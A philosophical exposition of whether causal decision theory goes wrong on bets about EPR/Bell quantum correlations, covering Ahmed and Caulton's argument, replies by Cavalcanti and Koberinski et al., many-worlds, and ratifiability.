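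On the other two hypotheses, the particles carry no lists. But Ahmed and Caulton argue that a causal theorist must still reason as if they did, because she must treat events as independent if no cause connects them. Suppose that on a particular run, with both switches on 3, detector A has a chance a of showing "yes" and detector B has a chance b. If the readings are independent, the chance of a match is

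ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

This equals 1 only if a and b are both 1 or both 0. The same is true of the other settings. If one detector's setting also makes no difference to the other's reading, the chances on each run amount to a list of definite answers, and the calculation proceeds as before.

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell’s theorem*, had already noticed the general pattern. Let r and s be the readings at the two detectors, and i and j their settings. According to Cavalcanti, CDT uses the probability

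Σ P(K) × P(r | i & K) × P(s | j & K),

where the Ks are dependency hypotheses. Theories on which the particles carry instructions use a formula of the same form, with the instructions in place of K, and Bell proved that no such formula fits the statistics. Cavalcanti concludes that a causal theorist could go on betting against quantum mechanics whatever evidence she collected.

His own game has an agent at each detector. In a note to *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton object that he treats both agents' choices as acts, when from either agent's point of view the other's choice is part of the state of the world. Each agent, they say, should use whatever evidence she has about the other's choice. In Ahmed and Caulton's bets, one person makes all the choices.

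### How much credence is enough?

Few people are certain of any explanation of the correlations, so Ahmed and Caulton extend their argument to anyone who gives one of the three hypotheses a credence above zero. They adjust the prizes to show how a small credence can make a difference.

Suppose you have credence 0.12 in correlated instructions and 0.88 in a theory on which CDT uses the correct figure of 25%. Suppose also that, given correlated instructions, you think each pair of settings has a 1/3 chance of matching. Your causal credence in a match is then

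0.88 × 1/4 + 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.26.

If the prize for "same" is $2.90, CDT values a bet on "same" at 0.26 × $2.90 = $0.754 and a bet on "different" at $0.74. EDT values them at $0.725 and $0.75. The theories disagree again, and the causal theorist wins 2.5 cents less per run on average than the evidential theorist.

If a causal theorist has a smaller credence in these hypotheses, the bookmaker has to offer a prize closer to $3, at which the two bets are equally good by the quantum figures, so she loses less by following CDT. Even if she almost rules out the hypotheses, she can be made to choose the worse bet, but only when it is nearly as good as the other one. This is less alarming than the original conflict, but she still knowingly chooses a bet that pays less on average.

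### Why many worlds escapes

Ahmed and Caulton concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation produces the conflict. Their calculation requires each detector to show a single reading on each run. In Everett's universe, each detector shows "yes" in some branches and "no" in others. With the switches set to 1 and 2, the detectors match in branches with a total weight of 1/4 and differ in branches with a total weight of 3/4.

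As with the $3 bet, your only dependency hypothesis includes this whole pattern of branches, so you don't have to work out the chance of each reading separately and multiply them. If you value your successors by weight, as Wallace thinks you should, "same" is worth $0.50 and "different" is worth $0.75 under both theories.

Someone who counted branches might find four kinds (yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no) and give them equal importance. She would value "same" at $1 and "different" at $0.50, so she would bet against the statistics. But she would also do this under EDT, so her mistake would be about how to value branches rather than causation.

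For these bets, a universe in which every result happens is one of the safer settings for CDT, even though the theory judges acts by their results. CDT gets into trouble when each run has just one result and the correlation between results has no cause of the kind the theory counts.

### Should a causal theorist use the quantum probabilities?

In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017) reply that CDT recommends betting on "different" too. The formula that Harper devised with Gibbard uses your credence that the detectors would match if you chose certain settings. That credence should equal what you take the chance of a match to be, and all the evidence indicates that this chance is 1/4, whether or not anything causes the correlation.

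They deny that these are Newcomb problems, because your choice of bet neither influences the readings nor gives you evidence about them. You could even choose between "same" and "different" after the detectors had recorded their results, as long as you hadn't seen them.

Koberinski and colleagues also accuse Ahmed and Caulton of contradicting their own hypotheses. To multiply the chances of the two readings, you must assume that the readings are independent given the settings, which contradicts the hypothesis of correlated readings. You must also assume that the reading at one detector doesn't depend on the setting of the other, which contradicts the hypothesis of distant settings. Even an evidentialist who accepted both assumptions would bet against the evidence.

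Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this reply. They say that the chances relevant to CDT are those on a particular run, which may vary from run to run and needn't equal long-run frequencies, as in Newcomb's problem. But variation alone can't produce the observed 25%. If the chances on every run guarantee that at least one of the three pairs of settings matches, so does their average over all the runs. The runs on which you choose a given pair must therefore be an unrepresentative sample, which brings back the correlation between the settings and the particles.

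Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures causal influence in the way the argument requires. Suppose you have already run the experiment with both switches on 3, but don't know what the detectors showed. Buying a ticket that pays $1 for a match doesn't influence the result. If this meant that the chance of a match given that you buy is 1/2, it would also be 1/2 given that you don't buy, and so 1/2 overall, even though the detectors are already showing the same answer. *Decision and Dependence*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis co-advised by Ahmed, also defends CDT and argues that the quantum objections are based on a misunderstanding of it.

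### Is that still a causal theory?

Koberinski and colleagues say that a causal theorist should take account of all *lawlike* correlations, those that follow from the laws of nature, whether or not they are causal. They think talk of causes in CDT always stood in for talk of physical dependencies. They admit that Ahmed would have a good argument against CDT if it had to ignore non-causal correlations.

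But CDT can't count every lawlike correlation and still recommend taking both boxes in every Newcomb problem. If a law of nature connected people's choices with earlier predictions, without either causing the other, a theory that counted this correlation would recommend taking only one box.

A causal theorist needn't go that far to handle correlated readings. The correlation is between two results, not between her act and something she can't influence. She can't control what either detector shows, but by setting both switches she determines whether the chance of a match is 1 or 1/4, and only that chance matters for the bet. With Lewis's formula, she can use these chances without knowing what connects the two readings.

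If the laws imply that the far reading would have had a different chance if the bettor had turned the near switch, Hedden's counterfactual theory takes this dependence into account, even if no cause connects the switch to the reading. Someone who insists on causation in a narrower sense must ignore it. The disagreement is therefore about more than the theory's name, because it affects which bet she should take.

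Correlated instructions are a harder case, because here the agent's choice of settings is evidence about something it doesn't influence. Koberinski and colleagues reply that a theorem of Bell, Kochen and Specker rules out such lists of instructions. But the theorem doesn't seem to exclude lists for just these three settings. If the lists can vary with the experimenter's choice, they can reproduce all the statistics in this experiment.

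Even so, the bet differs from Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is ratifiable. Suppose the prize for "same" is $2.10 and you are about to choose settings 1 and 2. You are now 75% confident that the list has different answers for them. Whenever it does, its answer for 3 must match one of the two. So either 1 and 3 or 2 and 3 has at least a 3/8 chance of matching, and betting on "same" there is worth at least 3/8 × $2.10, or about $0.79, which is more than the $0.75 you expect from "different" on the pair you have chosen. But if you switch, the same reasoning applies to your new pair. None of the six bets is ratifiable, so a causal theorist who believes in correlated instructions has the same problem as in Death in Damascus, since whichever bet she settles on, she expects another to pay more. An evidentialist bets on "different" and expects to win $0.75.
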